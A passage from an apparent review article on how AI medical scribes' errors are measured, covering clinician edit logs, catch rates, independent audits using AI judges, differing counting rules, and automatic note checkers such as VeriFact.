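The true number could be higher, because the ratings leave out any errors that the physicians missed. They also rated half of the drafts more than 3.9 hours after the visit and a quarter more than 21 hours after, when they could easily have forgotten a passing remark about a cough. However, the form defined an omission as anything the physician would have put in their own note, so some of the 64 may reflect personal preference. Taylor and colleagues suggest that future studies have several reviewers compare the notes with transcripts.

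### Why an edit rate is not a catch rate

The company that supplied the scribe also calculated how much the physicians edited, although technical problems limited the data to 960 notes. The median edit rate was 9.0%, and individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited.

The company calculated the edit rate by dividing the number of words a physician added, replaced or deleted by the number of words in the final note. A physician who only adds text can therefore have a high edit rate without changing anything the AI wrote. In the Melbourne emergency department, Akhlaghi and colleagues found that clinicians added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero, and the final notes had a median of 203 words. A note with those values would have an edit rate of about 25%.

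We can't tell whether the physician who changed 1.9% reviewed less carefully than the one who changed 69.3%. The first may have had straightforward patients and good drafts, and the second may dislike the scribe's style. To judge how well they reviewed, we'd need to know which drafts were faulty. The table below shows 100 drafts. Its totals (5 with a serious error, 15 unedited) are close to those at UC Davis, but the four numbers inside it are invented.

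| | Edited | Not edited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error in the draft | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| No serious error in the draft | 81 | 14 | 95 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

An edit log records only the totals in the bottom row. Those totals could also come from a clinic where physicians edited all five faulty drafts, or from one where they edited none.

The 4 in the top row may also include edits that left the serious error in place. A physician may fix the spelling of a name and miss the wrong dose two lines below. In the portal simulation, several physicians edited faulty replies without removing the error. If two of the four edits removed the serious error, the catch rate would be 40% in a clinic where physicians edited 85% of their drafts.

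The 14 unedited drafts without a serious error are just as ambiguous, because the log doesn't show whether a physician read a draft carefully or signed it unread.

Taylor and colleagues had ratings and edit data from the same pilot, but they don't report whether physicians edited the drafts they had rated as faulty. They say they are now studying how the two relate. For long-term monitoring, they recommend tracking the share of notes that physicians edit heavily and the share they don't edit at all, since a change in either could be a sign that physicians have become less vigilant.

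If a physician who used to leave 10% of notes unedited now leaves 60%, someone should find out why. The physician may have come to trust the drafts more, or the drafts may have improved. Comparing the log with the dates of software updates would help distinguish the two. If edits drop for everyone in the week after an update, the drafts probably changed, while a slow decline between updates looks more like growing trust. To be certain, the hospital would still have to compare some unedited notes with their transcripts.

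None of the edit studies here tracks the same clinicians' edit rates month by month, so it's unknown whether clinicians typically edit less as they get used to a scribe. This gap is surprising because companies already have the data.

### What happened to errors in dictated notes

Researchers can measure a catch rate if they have the source, the draft and the signed version of the same document. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) uses all three for 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016 at hospitals in Massachusetts and Colorado. O'Kane and colleagues cite the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% in this study as evidence that human review works.

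Those percentages are the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error, not the share of errors that remained. An error was clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interprets the note and so affect the patient's care, including indirectly through billing or a lawsuit. Two people reviewed each note. A professional transcriptionist corrected the software's transcript of the dictation, and then the physician read and signed it.

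| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in all notes |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors by 91%. The physicians then reduced the remainder by 49%, from 41 to 21. So most of the improvement came from the transcriptionists, whose job was to correct the text and who could listen to the recording.

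The 49% is the more relevant figure for AI scribes, since the clinician usually checks the draft alone. It's higher than the one-third catch rate in the portal simulation, but it comes from only 41 errors, and the two tasks were quite different. The physicians had dictated the notes themselves, so they knew what each sentence should say. The errors a transcriptionist had missed may also have been unusually hard to spot. If physicians working alone had caught half of the original 468 errors, the signed notes would still have contained about one significant error each, rather than one in every ten notes.

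Some physicians don't seem to have read their notes at all. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a blank with question marks for the physician to fill in. These marks are very easy to see, but sixteen of the signed notes (7.4%) still had them, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant.

Zhou and colleagues warned in 2018 that errors might increase if hospitals left all the editing to clinicians without giving them enough time to do it. Ambient scribes have largely created that arrangement. One exception is a service described by O'Kane and colleagues that combines an ambient scribe with review by human scribes, but they cite it for a 12.1% increase in a measure of physicians' billable work, not for accuracy.

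### What clinicians change, and why

Edit logs are more informative if someone reads the edits. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the edits to 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, written with two commercial scribes between September 2024 and August 2025. Software compared the drafts with the final text and marked 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements. The team grouped these into 713 "edit units", each containing the sentences around a change, and eight coders labelled what had changed. A unit could have several labels, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

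| What changed | Edit units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures, tests and lab orders | 285 (40.0%) | "EEG not done" deleted |
| Symptoms | 216 (30.3%) | "cramping" became "cramping at night" |
| Medication | 195 (27.3%) | "one pump" became "500 mg" |
| Diagnosis | 185 (25.9%) | "epilepsy" became "refractory focal epilepsy" |
| Past medical history | 135 (18.9%) | earlier visit to a kidney specialist added |
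| Social context | 127 (17.8%) | "lives with spouse" added |
| Names and demographics | 63 (8.8%) | misspelled name corrected |
| Lay or medical wording | 51 (7.2%) | "pain" became "myalgia" |
| Abbreviations | 32 (4.5%) | "right arm" became "R arm" |
| Certainty | 29 (4.1%) | "due to" became "likely due to" |
| Empathy and politeness | 22 (3.1%) | "It was a pleasure to see" the patient added |

Clinicians mostly changed clinical content, which suggests that they do more than polish the prose. This supports sign-off review. But only some of the 195 medication changes corrected a wrong drug or dose. Others added a detail that nobody had mentioned in the visit, or replaced a brand name with a generic one. Guo and colleagues had no recordings, and they didn't check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct. They also sampled only notes with at least one edited section, so their results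 don't cover notes that clinicians left unedited. Agreement between the coders was moderate (0.57, where 1 is perfect).

#### Motives other than accuracy

In January and February 2026, the same group interviewed 30 Irvine clinicians who used Abridge's scribe, most of them frequently (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*). Seventeen said they edited to correct factual, transcription or attribution errors. More said they edited to make the note complete and specific enough for their specialty (25), to meet billing and legal requirements (25), or to make it shorter and more professional (26).

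These are counts of people rather than edits, and the interviewers had shown those people examples of each kind of edit. Still, they show that a high edit rate can have little to do with catching errors. A surgeon may add the number of weeks of physical therapy that an insurer requires before paying for an operation. A rheumatologist who has decided that a patient doesn't have lupus may write "low suspicion for lupus" as legal protection.

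The factual errors they described could be serious. In one case, the scribe recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. In another, a nurse came into the room to discuss chemotherapy orders for someone else, and the scribe included the discussion in the patient's note. A doctor who was there would probably notice either error, but a colleague reading the note a year later would have little reason to doubt it.

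Several clinicians also complained that the scribe turned a possibility into a definite diagnosis. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) supports this complaint. Where clinicians replaced text in AI drafts, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. The shift varied in size between vendors, so it probably reflects the scribe's wording as well as doctors' general caution.

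Clinicians differ greatly in how much they edit. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) identified a group of 28 heavy editors (13.5%), who probably restructured whole drafts. Heavy editing wasn't clearly associated with specialty (p = 0.083). At UC Davis, the median edit rate was 34.4% in ear, nose and throat surgery and 8.3% in family practice, but the surgical figure comes from 21 notes by at most three doctors, so it may largely reflect one person's habits.

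### Checking drafts against the chart in a rehabilitation department

Hospitals can check AI drafts against patient records instead of relying on what clinicians notice while they work. At another Kyoto hospital, therapists use an AI service from the Japanese company Ubie to draft rehabilitation discharge summaries. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, Nakano and Imura (2026) randomly selected 11 of these drafts and compared every statement with the patient's records, using the CREOLA categories.

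They found 19 hallucinations and one omission, and only two drafts had no errors. Ten of the hallucinations and the omission were major, an average of one major error per draft. Five of the six fabrications were major, including comorbidities that the patient didn't have. Another 12 hallucinations were "contextual", mostly old test results or levels of assistance presented as current. Discharge summaries are especially prone to this error because the chart contains many measurements of the same thing, each correct when it was recorded.

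The near absence of omissions is surprising, since omissions outnumbered hallucinations in both the CREOLA experiments and the UC Davis ratings. Nakano and Imura's method may explain it. They started from the statements in the draft and looked for support in the chart, which is a good way to find hallucinations but a poor way to find missing information. The CREOLA doctors also checked in the other direction, from the transcript to the note.

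Therapists had to check and correct each summary before it became final. After the AI was introduced, the median time to produce a summary fell from 23 minutes to 10, including the checking. The comparison covers only 38 summaries, and the therapists timed themselves with a stopwatch. Nobody examined the final versions, so the study doesn't show how many of the 20 errors the therapists caught, or whether they checked everything they were supposed to.

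The department wrote its own prompt and had reached version 4.0 by the time of the study. Each version added instructions to suppress hallucinations that had appeared in earlier drafts. The team didn't systematically archive the earlier versions, so it can't show whether three rounds of refinement reduced errors. Other departments could avoid this problem by saving each prompt along with the drafts it produced.

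Nakano and Imura worry that the prompt is getting too complex and suggest splitting it into simpler steps, such as one prompt to extract the patient's current function and another to cross-check the list of comorbidities. An extra step improved summaries of long hospital charts in Klang and colleagues' experiment, but made visit notes much worse in CREOLA.

### How edits get back to the prompt

Clinicians' feedback reaches developers mainly as edits, star ratings and written comments. An edit shows exactly where the draft and the signed note differ, but not why. A star rating covers the whole note, so two stars could mean a dangerous dose or a long-winded history. A written comment can explain the problem, but it takes time to write, and the clinician has already fixed the note.

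To improve the prompt from these edits and ratings, a developer can group similar edits, look for an instruction the prompt may lack, and test a new version on old consultations. For example, if hundreds of doctors change "due to" into "likely due to", the developer might tell the model to state a cause as certain only when the clinician did. Someone still has to decide which edits should lead to a change in the prompt.

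In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied the assessment and plan in notes from 30,000 visits where clinicians had used a commercial scribe. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one "ungrounded" edit, meaning a change that the model's input didn't support. For example, the doctor may have seen a new lab result or spoken to a colleague after the recording ended. Such an edit can be correct, but the model could only have produced it by guessing.

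Suppose that doctors keep adding potassium levels to their notes, and a developer responds by instructing the model to "always include recent lab results". If the model has no access to lab results, it may start inventing them, so an instruction meant to fix omissions would cause hallucinations.

Jeong and colleagues studied a similar problem but used edits to train the model rather than to refine its prompt. Because real edits are confidential, they had a language model create artificial ones for discharge summaries from 5,821 hospital admissions, based on what the patients' clinicians had written. Three small open models trained on all the edits came closer to the clinicians' summaries but also produced more unsupported content. When the team removed unsupported edits and those that reflected an individual clinician's style before training, the models kept much of the improvement and mostly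 avoided the extra unsupported content.

The edits were artificial and several of the researchers worked for Abridge, so an independent test with real edits would be useful. The lesson probably applies to prompts too. Before developers act on an edit, they should check whether the information was in the transcript or chart. They can't do this if the hospital has already deleted the recording and transcript. Edits that reflect a clinician's personal taste belong in that clinician's settings. Several of the Irvine clinicians wanted this kind of control, including the ability to tell the scribe to rewrite part of a note.

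#### When careless reviewers send no corrections

Even a perfect filter can only sort the edits that reviewers make. For example, two clinics might each produce 1,000 drafts with the same scribe, and 100 drafts in each clinic might leave out an allergy. If reviewers restore the allergy in 80 drafts at the first clinic and 10 at the second, the scribe will appear from the company's log to make one-eighth as many errors at the second clinic, where 90 notes still lack an allergy. A company that uses these counts to decide where to improve the prompt will start with the first clinic, although its reviewers already catch most of the omissions.

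Developers will also receive more corrections of misspelled names than of omitted symptoms such as a cough. Clinicians who edit heavily have a disproportionate influence. If 28 of them rewrite every draft as bullet points, developers who simply count edits could conclude that everyone wants bullet points.

The risk is greatest when a company chooses between prompts by their edit rates. Suppose nobody mentioned allergies during a visit. If one prompt makes the model write "allergies: not discussed", the doctor fills in the answer. If another makes it write "no known allergies" and the doctor accepts it, that prompt gets fewer edits and perhaps higher ratings, although its note is worse. Repeatedly keeping the prompt with the fewest edits would select for accurate drafts, but also for errors that reviewers don't notice.

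Asking clinicians for more feedback would help only to a limited extent. The UC Davis form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, which would add up to 16 minutes a day for a doctor with 26 patients. That is about as much time as scribes saved per day in the study of five US health systems. Doctors who don't read their drafts would also have nothing to report.

A better remedy is to check a random sample of unedited notes for major errors, since the edit log records these notes as successes. At the CREOLA rate of £5 per doctor per note, two doctors could compare 100 notes with the transcripts for £1,000.

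## Independent audits of notes and how the counting rule changes the result

Auditors who compare AI drafts with the recordings can catch errors the signing doctor missed, so their counts should be the best evidence of how many errors a draft contains. But published counts vary widely, and much of the variation may come from differences in review standards, the rules for what counts as an error.

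### Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians

In April 2026, Ashok Reddy of the Veterans Affairs Puget Sound Health Care System in Seattle and colleagues published a comparison of AI and human notes in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They recorded five primary care consultations in which actors played the patients. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, produced notes from the recordings. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing their source. NEJM Clinician reports that six raters scored each note.

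The average scores, out of 50, appear in *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026).

| Consultation | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain, loud background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain, patient and clinician wearing masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse care manager | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
| Pharmacy visit, patient with a non-English accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
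| New patient, both speakers with non-English accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

The human notes scored higher in every case, although the last two differences were not statistically significant. The noisy back pain recording accounted for more than half of the total gap. In the other four cases, the AI notes scored about five points lower on average.

The clinicians heard the same noise and still wrote good notes, so the AI scribes probably failed at transcription, and a better prompt would do little to fix that. A clinic might learn more by trying a scribe in its noisiest room than by reading the scribe's average score.

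These averages may hide large differences between products. The team's contracts prevented it from interpreting the results for specific vendors, so readers can't tell whether all 11 scribes struggled with the back pain case or a few failed completely. The human writers also had an easier task than doctors in a clinic, who write notes while other patients wait.

Reddy and colleagues conclude that clinicians should treat AI notes as drafts to review and edit. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) repeats this advice as its main takeaway for doctors. The advice is sensible, but nobody edited the AI notes in Reddy's study, so the scores don't show whether a few minutes of review would have closed the gap with the human notes.

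### What a PDQI-9 score means

The raters used a modified version of PDQI-9, the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) describes the original, in which raters score a note from 1 to 5 on each of nine attributes: up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and internally consistent. The total can range from 9 to 45. Reddy and colleagues dropped "up to date" and added freedom from hallucination and freedom from bias, which raised the maximum to 50. HealthDay (2026) reports that the AI notes trailed the human ones most on being thorough, organized and useful, by 1.0 to 1.2 points on each.

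Like other quality ratings, these scores can't be converted into errors per note. If the scribe in the knee example changed weekly methotrexate to daily, a rater might lower the accuracy score from 5 to 1 and leave everything else at 5, so the note would still get 46 out of 50.

It's also doubtful that raters agree on the scores. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Walker and colleagues in which two people rated each of 220 emergency department notes. The correlation between their scores was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the scores depended more on who rated the note than on the note itself.

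Other researchers are more positive about the scale. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of notes at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, describes it as valid and highly reliable. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, report high agreement between raters on most items of their modified version. They point out that the original validation used hospital admission notes in internal medicine, so the scale may work better there than in an emergency department.

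Palm and colleagues also measured agreement differently, using a statistic called r<sub>WG</sub>, which measures whether the scores for one note are closer together than random scores would be. A correlation instead measures whether two raters give their higher scores to the same notes. If two raters each tossed a coin to give every note a 4 or a 5, their r<sub>WG</sub> would be at least 0.75 for each note, which Palm and colleagues class as high agreement, but the correlation between their scores would be about zero. Raters can therefore agree that most notes are fairly good without agreeing on which ones are better.

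Random disagreement between raters is unlikely to explain a gap of 23.5 points, particularly with six raters per note, but it matters more for small differences. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a scoping review, describes a trial with 18 emergency physicians in which notes from DAX scored 39 and notes from Abridge scored 36.5. That 2.5-point difference alone isn't a good reason for a hospital to choose one scribe over the other.

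Some comparisons also favor AI. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation in an outpatient setting, AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and clinicians' notes averaged 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organized, but slightly less accurate. The evaluation compared only 18 pairs of notes, but it used clinicians' notes from current practice, which may be less polished than notes written for a study. The scoping review also describes a comparison of Abridge with human scribes in 710 emergency visits. Quality was similar for adults but lower with AI for children.

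### Counting errors in 565 notes

Fox and colleagues counted errors directly. In June and August 2026, they ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, labelled A, B and C. They took 102 of the consultations from PriMock and ACI-Bench, the public datasets that Asgari and colleagues used in the CREOLA experiments, and wrote the other 40 themselves. Scribes B and C listened to replayed audio, while Scribe A received the transcripts and produced two notes for each, using different templates. Together, the scribes produced 565 notes.

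AI models did the counting in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model rated the importance of each candidate, and the team kept the 5,898 that it rated medium or high.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each tried to refute every remaining candidate, using the full note and transcript.
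4. A candidate counted as an error if both models upheld it. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

The models upheld 618 candidate errors in 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes had at least one error (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Because several searches could find the same error, the team estimates that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors, or roughly one for every two notes. A cruder grouping method gave 352 to 529 distinct errors.

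The scribes had no access to a patient record, so they couldn't look up a name or sex, as many clinics' systems would allow. Excluding the findings of invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%. The rate for scribes connected to a record could differ, because a record could prevent other errors or introduce outdated information.

The overall result also depends on which consultations the team chose. The models found errors in 43% of the PriMock notes, 28% of the ACI-Bench notes, and 17% of the notes from the team's own consultations. That last group had the lowest rate even though most of its consultations contained deliberate traps, such as details that scribes tend to mishandle, so the traps didn't inflate the total.

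Lead author Sebastian Fox works at Composo, and he and his co-authors build AI evaluation tools commercially. The company could benefit if hospitals conclude that scribes make many errors and that those errors are difficult to measure. The paper discloses this interest and says the study used none of the company's commercial products. The team released its prompts and all 618 findings with quotes from the transcripts, so others can check whether the quotes support the findings. It withheld the full notes because of the scribe companies' terms.

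#### What went wrong

The five largest groups of errors were these.

| Type of error | Findings | Estimated distinct errors | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 47 | 33 | Ibuprofen for menstrual cramps became nifedipine, a blood pressure drug |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
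| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 32 | 22 | The doctor suspected gastroenteritis, but the note contained only the advice |
| Invented dates | 44 | 20 | 17 | "Yesterday" became a specific calendar date |
| Examination that never took place | 42 | 13 | 10 | A note from a telephone call described a rash under "physical examination" |

In several of these groups, the scribes filled a gap with something specific instead of leaving it blank. In one chest pain consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Fox and colleagues didn't count how often the scribes correctly marked something as unknown, so it's unclear how often they fill gaps this way.

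All 53 findings about missing diagnoses came from Scribe A, with both of its templates. This looks like a fault in how the product structures its notes, which its developer might be able to fix with one instruction to record what the doctor told the patient. The other product-specific results are harder to interpret. Scribe C had the highest share of notes with errors (42.3%, compared with 40.4% for Scribe B), but the order reversed once the team excluded invented identities and dates.

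Another 46 findings involved plans or options recorded in the notes as finished actions. For example, a doctor planned to arrange an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but the note listed it as already done. The next doctor might then look for a result instead of ordering the test.

#### Clinicians who agreed with almost everything

Two clinicians checked small samples of the candidates without knowing which ones the models had upheld. One was an author who had designed the counting method. The other, Hannah Warren-Miell, had no other involvement in the study.

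| Clinician | Upheld candidates judged genuine | Rejected candidates judged genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Physician author | 20 of 21 | 9 of 9 |
| Hannah Warren-Miell | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 |

The upheld and rejected candidates both did very well with the clinicians, who accepted 45 of the 46 they saw.

The rejected candidates may well have been real errors, since Fox and colleagues drew them from those that the models rated as highly important but rejected under a strict rule. If so, the models missed many errors, and 31.3% is too low. It's also possible that clinicians tend to agree when software presents a suspected error with a supporting quote, which would be another form of automation bias. The check can't distinguish between these explanations because the samples contained no deliberately false candidates. If the team had mixed in 20, it could have measured how often each clinician accepted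 them.

Even experienced clinicians disagree about what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite a preprint in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

### One set of candidates, four standards

Fox and colleagues told the models to reject a candidate if doing so was "at all defensible", and to reject it when uncertain. The models also had to reject any candidate that was clinically immaterial or that reflected a normal documentation convention or a justified clinical inference.

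To test how much this strictness mattered, the team had Claude Opus 5 judge the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes under a more lenient instruction. It had to uphold any candidate error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the error was minor or arguable. The model, notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same.

| Who judged the candidates | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
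|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 as tiebreaker, strict instruction | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

So about a quarter of these notes contain an error, or nearly all of them do, depending on the instruction.

In the knee example, a reviewer with a lenient definition of error would report all three errors in the draft. A reviewer with a strict definition would certainly report the daily methotrexate, but might dismiss the invented family history as immaterial and argue that the doctor had no reason to record the cough. The second reviewer would then count one error instead of three, though both had read the transcript correctly.

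The two rules measure different things, so the higher count under the lenient rule isn't surprising. A hospital that wants to know how often a draft could harm someone needs a rule that excludes trivial errors, while one that wants to know how much its doctors will have to correct needs a rule that includes them. Comparing a scribe tested under the first rule with one tested under the second would be misleading, because the difference between 28% and 97% is larger than any plausible difference between competing products.

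The choice of model also changed the result. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. The setup with a second model and a tiebreaker, however, flagged the same share of notes as Claude Opus 5 alone.

None of these figures is the true error rate. The models could judge only the candidates from the earlier searches, and Fox and colleagues didn't check the 7,780 candidates that the importance filter had removed. They also ran the main procedure only once, so they don't know how much the count would vary between runs. The lenient result comes from one model, and another could have given a higher or lower figure.

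Research by two scribe companies, cited by Fox and colleagues, also shows how much the counting rule matters. In one preprint, the rate of flagged hallucinations fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers treated reasonable clinical inferences as supported. In the other, an automatic reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without it found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. The gap could mean that the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes or that most of the automatic reviewer's warnings were false alarms.

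### Why audits disagree about omissions

Most audits find that omissions are by far the most common type of error. They made up 90% of all errors in the CREOLA experiments, but only 23% in the study by Fox and colleagues. The audits below also differ in who looked for errors and how.

| Audit | How the team identified errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, first product | Residents read scripts aloud to the scribe, then flagged errors in the notes | 83% |
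| Biro and colleagues, second product | Same method | 54% |
| Anderson and colleagues, five products | Graders compared notes with a scoring guide for each case | 76% |
| Kernberg and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 | Experts looked for key elements from the transcript and script | 86% |
| Fox and colleagues, three products | AI models proposed errors and tried to refute them | 23% |

Nakano and Imura found only one omission, but they started from the draft. An auditor who starts with a list of everything that belongs in a note will easily find what is missing.

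Fox and colleagues ran a dedicated search for omissions and proposed 1,284. The models upheld only 6.1% of these, compared with 24.6% of fabrications and 32.2% of wrong doses or measurements. A dose can be checked against the transcript, but deciding that a note should have mentioned something requires judgment, and a model instructed to reject anything debatable can nearly always find a reason to reject an omission. If the models had upheld omissions from that search as often as fabrications, omissions would have made up about 44% of the errors instead of 23%.

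Auditors also need a rule for information that appears in the wrong place. For example, a note may mention a penicillin allergy in the history but leave the allergy field blank. Fox and colleagues' models generally didn't count this as an omission. Other researchers do, because a doctor who checks only the allergy field will miss it. GPT-5.5, which had helped judge the candidate omissions, reviewed 40 of the rejected ones and attributed ten of the rejections to the information being elsewhere in the note.

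The products themselves still matter. Biro and colleagues used the same method for both scribes, and the shares differed by 29 percentage points.

The share of errors that are omissions is also a poor measure of safety, because it rises when a developer halves a scribe's hallucinations and leaves its omissions unchanged, even though the notes have improved. The share of notes with at least one omission is more useful. Fox and colleagues found 15.4%, and Taylor and colleagues found 18.0% at UC Davis. The similarity may be a coincidence, since physicians at UC Davis rated their own drafts.

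The number of errors needs a clear definition. According to The Hospitalist, Taylor Anderson's team found an average of 3.0 errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm. Fox and colleagues found about one distinct error for every two notes. This sixfold difference doesn't show that scribes improved, because the teams used different cases, products and counting rules.

Percentages of sentences and percentages of notes are even easier to confuse. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, which can't be compared directly with errors in 31.3% of notes because a note contains many sentences. Notes in their study averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, a note of that length would have about a 35% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853²⁹ ≈ 0.35).

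### Comparing AI notes with human ones

Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes for comparison, so their study can't show whether the scribes did better or worse than doctors would have. Palm and colleagues, who all had ties to Suki, a company that sells an AI scribe, compared notes from Suki's product with physicians' notes for 97 recordings of real outpatient visits in five specialties. For each specialty, one physician who hadn't been at the visits wrote notes from the recordings. Two clinicians then rated both versions without knowing which was which.

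Raters found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. Under this counting rule, having a physician write the note would have reduced the rate by only 11 percentage points, not the full 31 that a reader might assume from the AI figure alone. Some of the statements counted as hallucinations in the physicians' notes may be reasonable inferences. A strict rule would raise both figures, but the comparison would still be informative if the raters applied the same rule to both versions.

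The physicians' notes scored slightly higher on average for quality (4.25 out of 5, versus 4.20), but the raters preferred the AI note more often (47% of the time, versus 39%). They found the AI notes more thorough and better organized, so a reader's preference is weak evidence of accuracy.

This is a company's study of its own product. Only five physicians wrote the human notes, so one careless or unusually careful writer could have changed the result. The selection of recordings may also have affected it. To protect privacy, the team excluded any recording with information that could identify the patient, which may have favored short or impersonal conversations. Only 126 of the 930 visits it screened were suitable.

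The studies by Reddy, Palm and Fox all examined AI notes that no clinician had edited or signed. Fox and colleagues found errors in 31.3% of drafts, but this figure does not measure how many errors a clinician would miss when signing. If clinicians corrected 90% of the faulty drafts, about 3% of signed notes would still have an error. If they corrected 10%, about 28% would. Fox and colleagues recommend studying which errors clinicians catch when reading at a realistic speed.

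A good study would compare three notes from each consultation: the AI draft, the same draft after a clinician has edited it, and a note that another clinician wrote without AI. Auditors would count errors in all three under one published rule, without knowing which kind of note they were reading. Comparing the first two would give the catch rate, and comparing the second and third would show whether reviewing AI drafts leads to better notes than writing notes without AI.

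About 240 notes of each kind would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as 31% versus 20%. Fox and colleagues spent around $530 on AI models to audit 565 notes, so auditing all 720 the same way would cost less than $700. Paying clinicians to write and edit the notes would cost far more, and human auditors would still have to check a sample, including some deliberately false accusations.

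### Where to look before signing

Clinicians can already use these audits to decide where to look. Fox and colleagues recommend that clinicians check these details before signing:

- whether the drugs, doses and allergies match what the patient and doctor said
- whether the note describes an examination that didn't take place
- whether the patient's name and sex are correct, if the record doesn't supply them
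- whether the note includes the diagnosis that the doctor gave the patient
- whether tests and prescriptions that the doctor only discussed appear as completed.

A doctor who has just seen the patient can check most of this from memory. After a telephone call, for instance, the doctor can notice within a few seconds that the note records a physical examination that never happened. The doctor should be especially careful with details that were hard to hear, because the scribe may have guessed them.

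The list is less helpful for omissions because it reflects the errors that met a strict standard, which favored those that are easy to prove. Like a quick check of doses and allergies, it could still miss the cough in the knee example.

Warren-Miell's timings show that an omission can take much longer to check than other errors. She needed less than 90 seconds for errors she could confirm from the note and a supporting quote. The slowest of her 16 items, a missing diagnosis, took almost 14 minutes because she had to read the whole transcript.

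## Tests of automatic checkers for generated notes

Comparing a draft with its source takes a clinician several minutes, which is too long for most sign-off reviews and too expensive for a developer who wants to test every version of a prompt. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a study in which a language model scored a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while physicians took around ten minutes. The model's scores agreed well with the physicians' scores (an intraclass correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect).

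Developers use four main designs and can combine them. The right-hand column shows what each design could do with the draft about the painful knee.

| Design | How it works | In the knee example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement checker | An LLM judge compares each statement in the draft with the transcript or chart | Flags "once daily" and the invented family history |
| Fact-listing checker | A model lists the facts in the source, then looks for each one in the draft | Flags the missing cough |
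| Self-correction | A model revises the draft before the clinician sees it | Changes "daily" to "weekly" |
| Source links | The software attaches each sentence to the passage it came from | Lets the doctor click on the dose and read "once a week" |

### Checking what a note says

Philip Chung and colleagues at Stanford University built VeriFact, which breaks a hospital-course summary into statements, retrieves related facts from the patient's record, and has a model judge whether the record supports each statement. VeriFact relies on the patient's own record instead of general medical knowledge, according to CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare*. This matters because a statement can make medical sense and still be wrong about the patient.

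The team tested VeriFact on 13,070 statements about 100 patients. At least three clinicians labelled each statement. VeriFact agreed with the clinicians on 93.2% of statements, while the clinicians' agreement with one another was at most 88.5%, according to Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text*.

VeriFact could have achieved this result while being only about as accurate as one clinician, which would still be very useful. Suppose two clinicians each label 94% of statements correctly on a yes-or-no question and make independent mistakes. They would agree with each other only about 89% of the time (0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 0.89), although each would agree with the correct labels 94% of the time.

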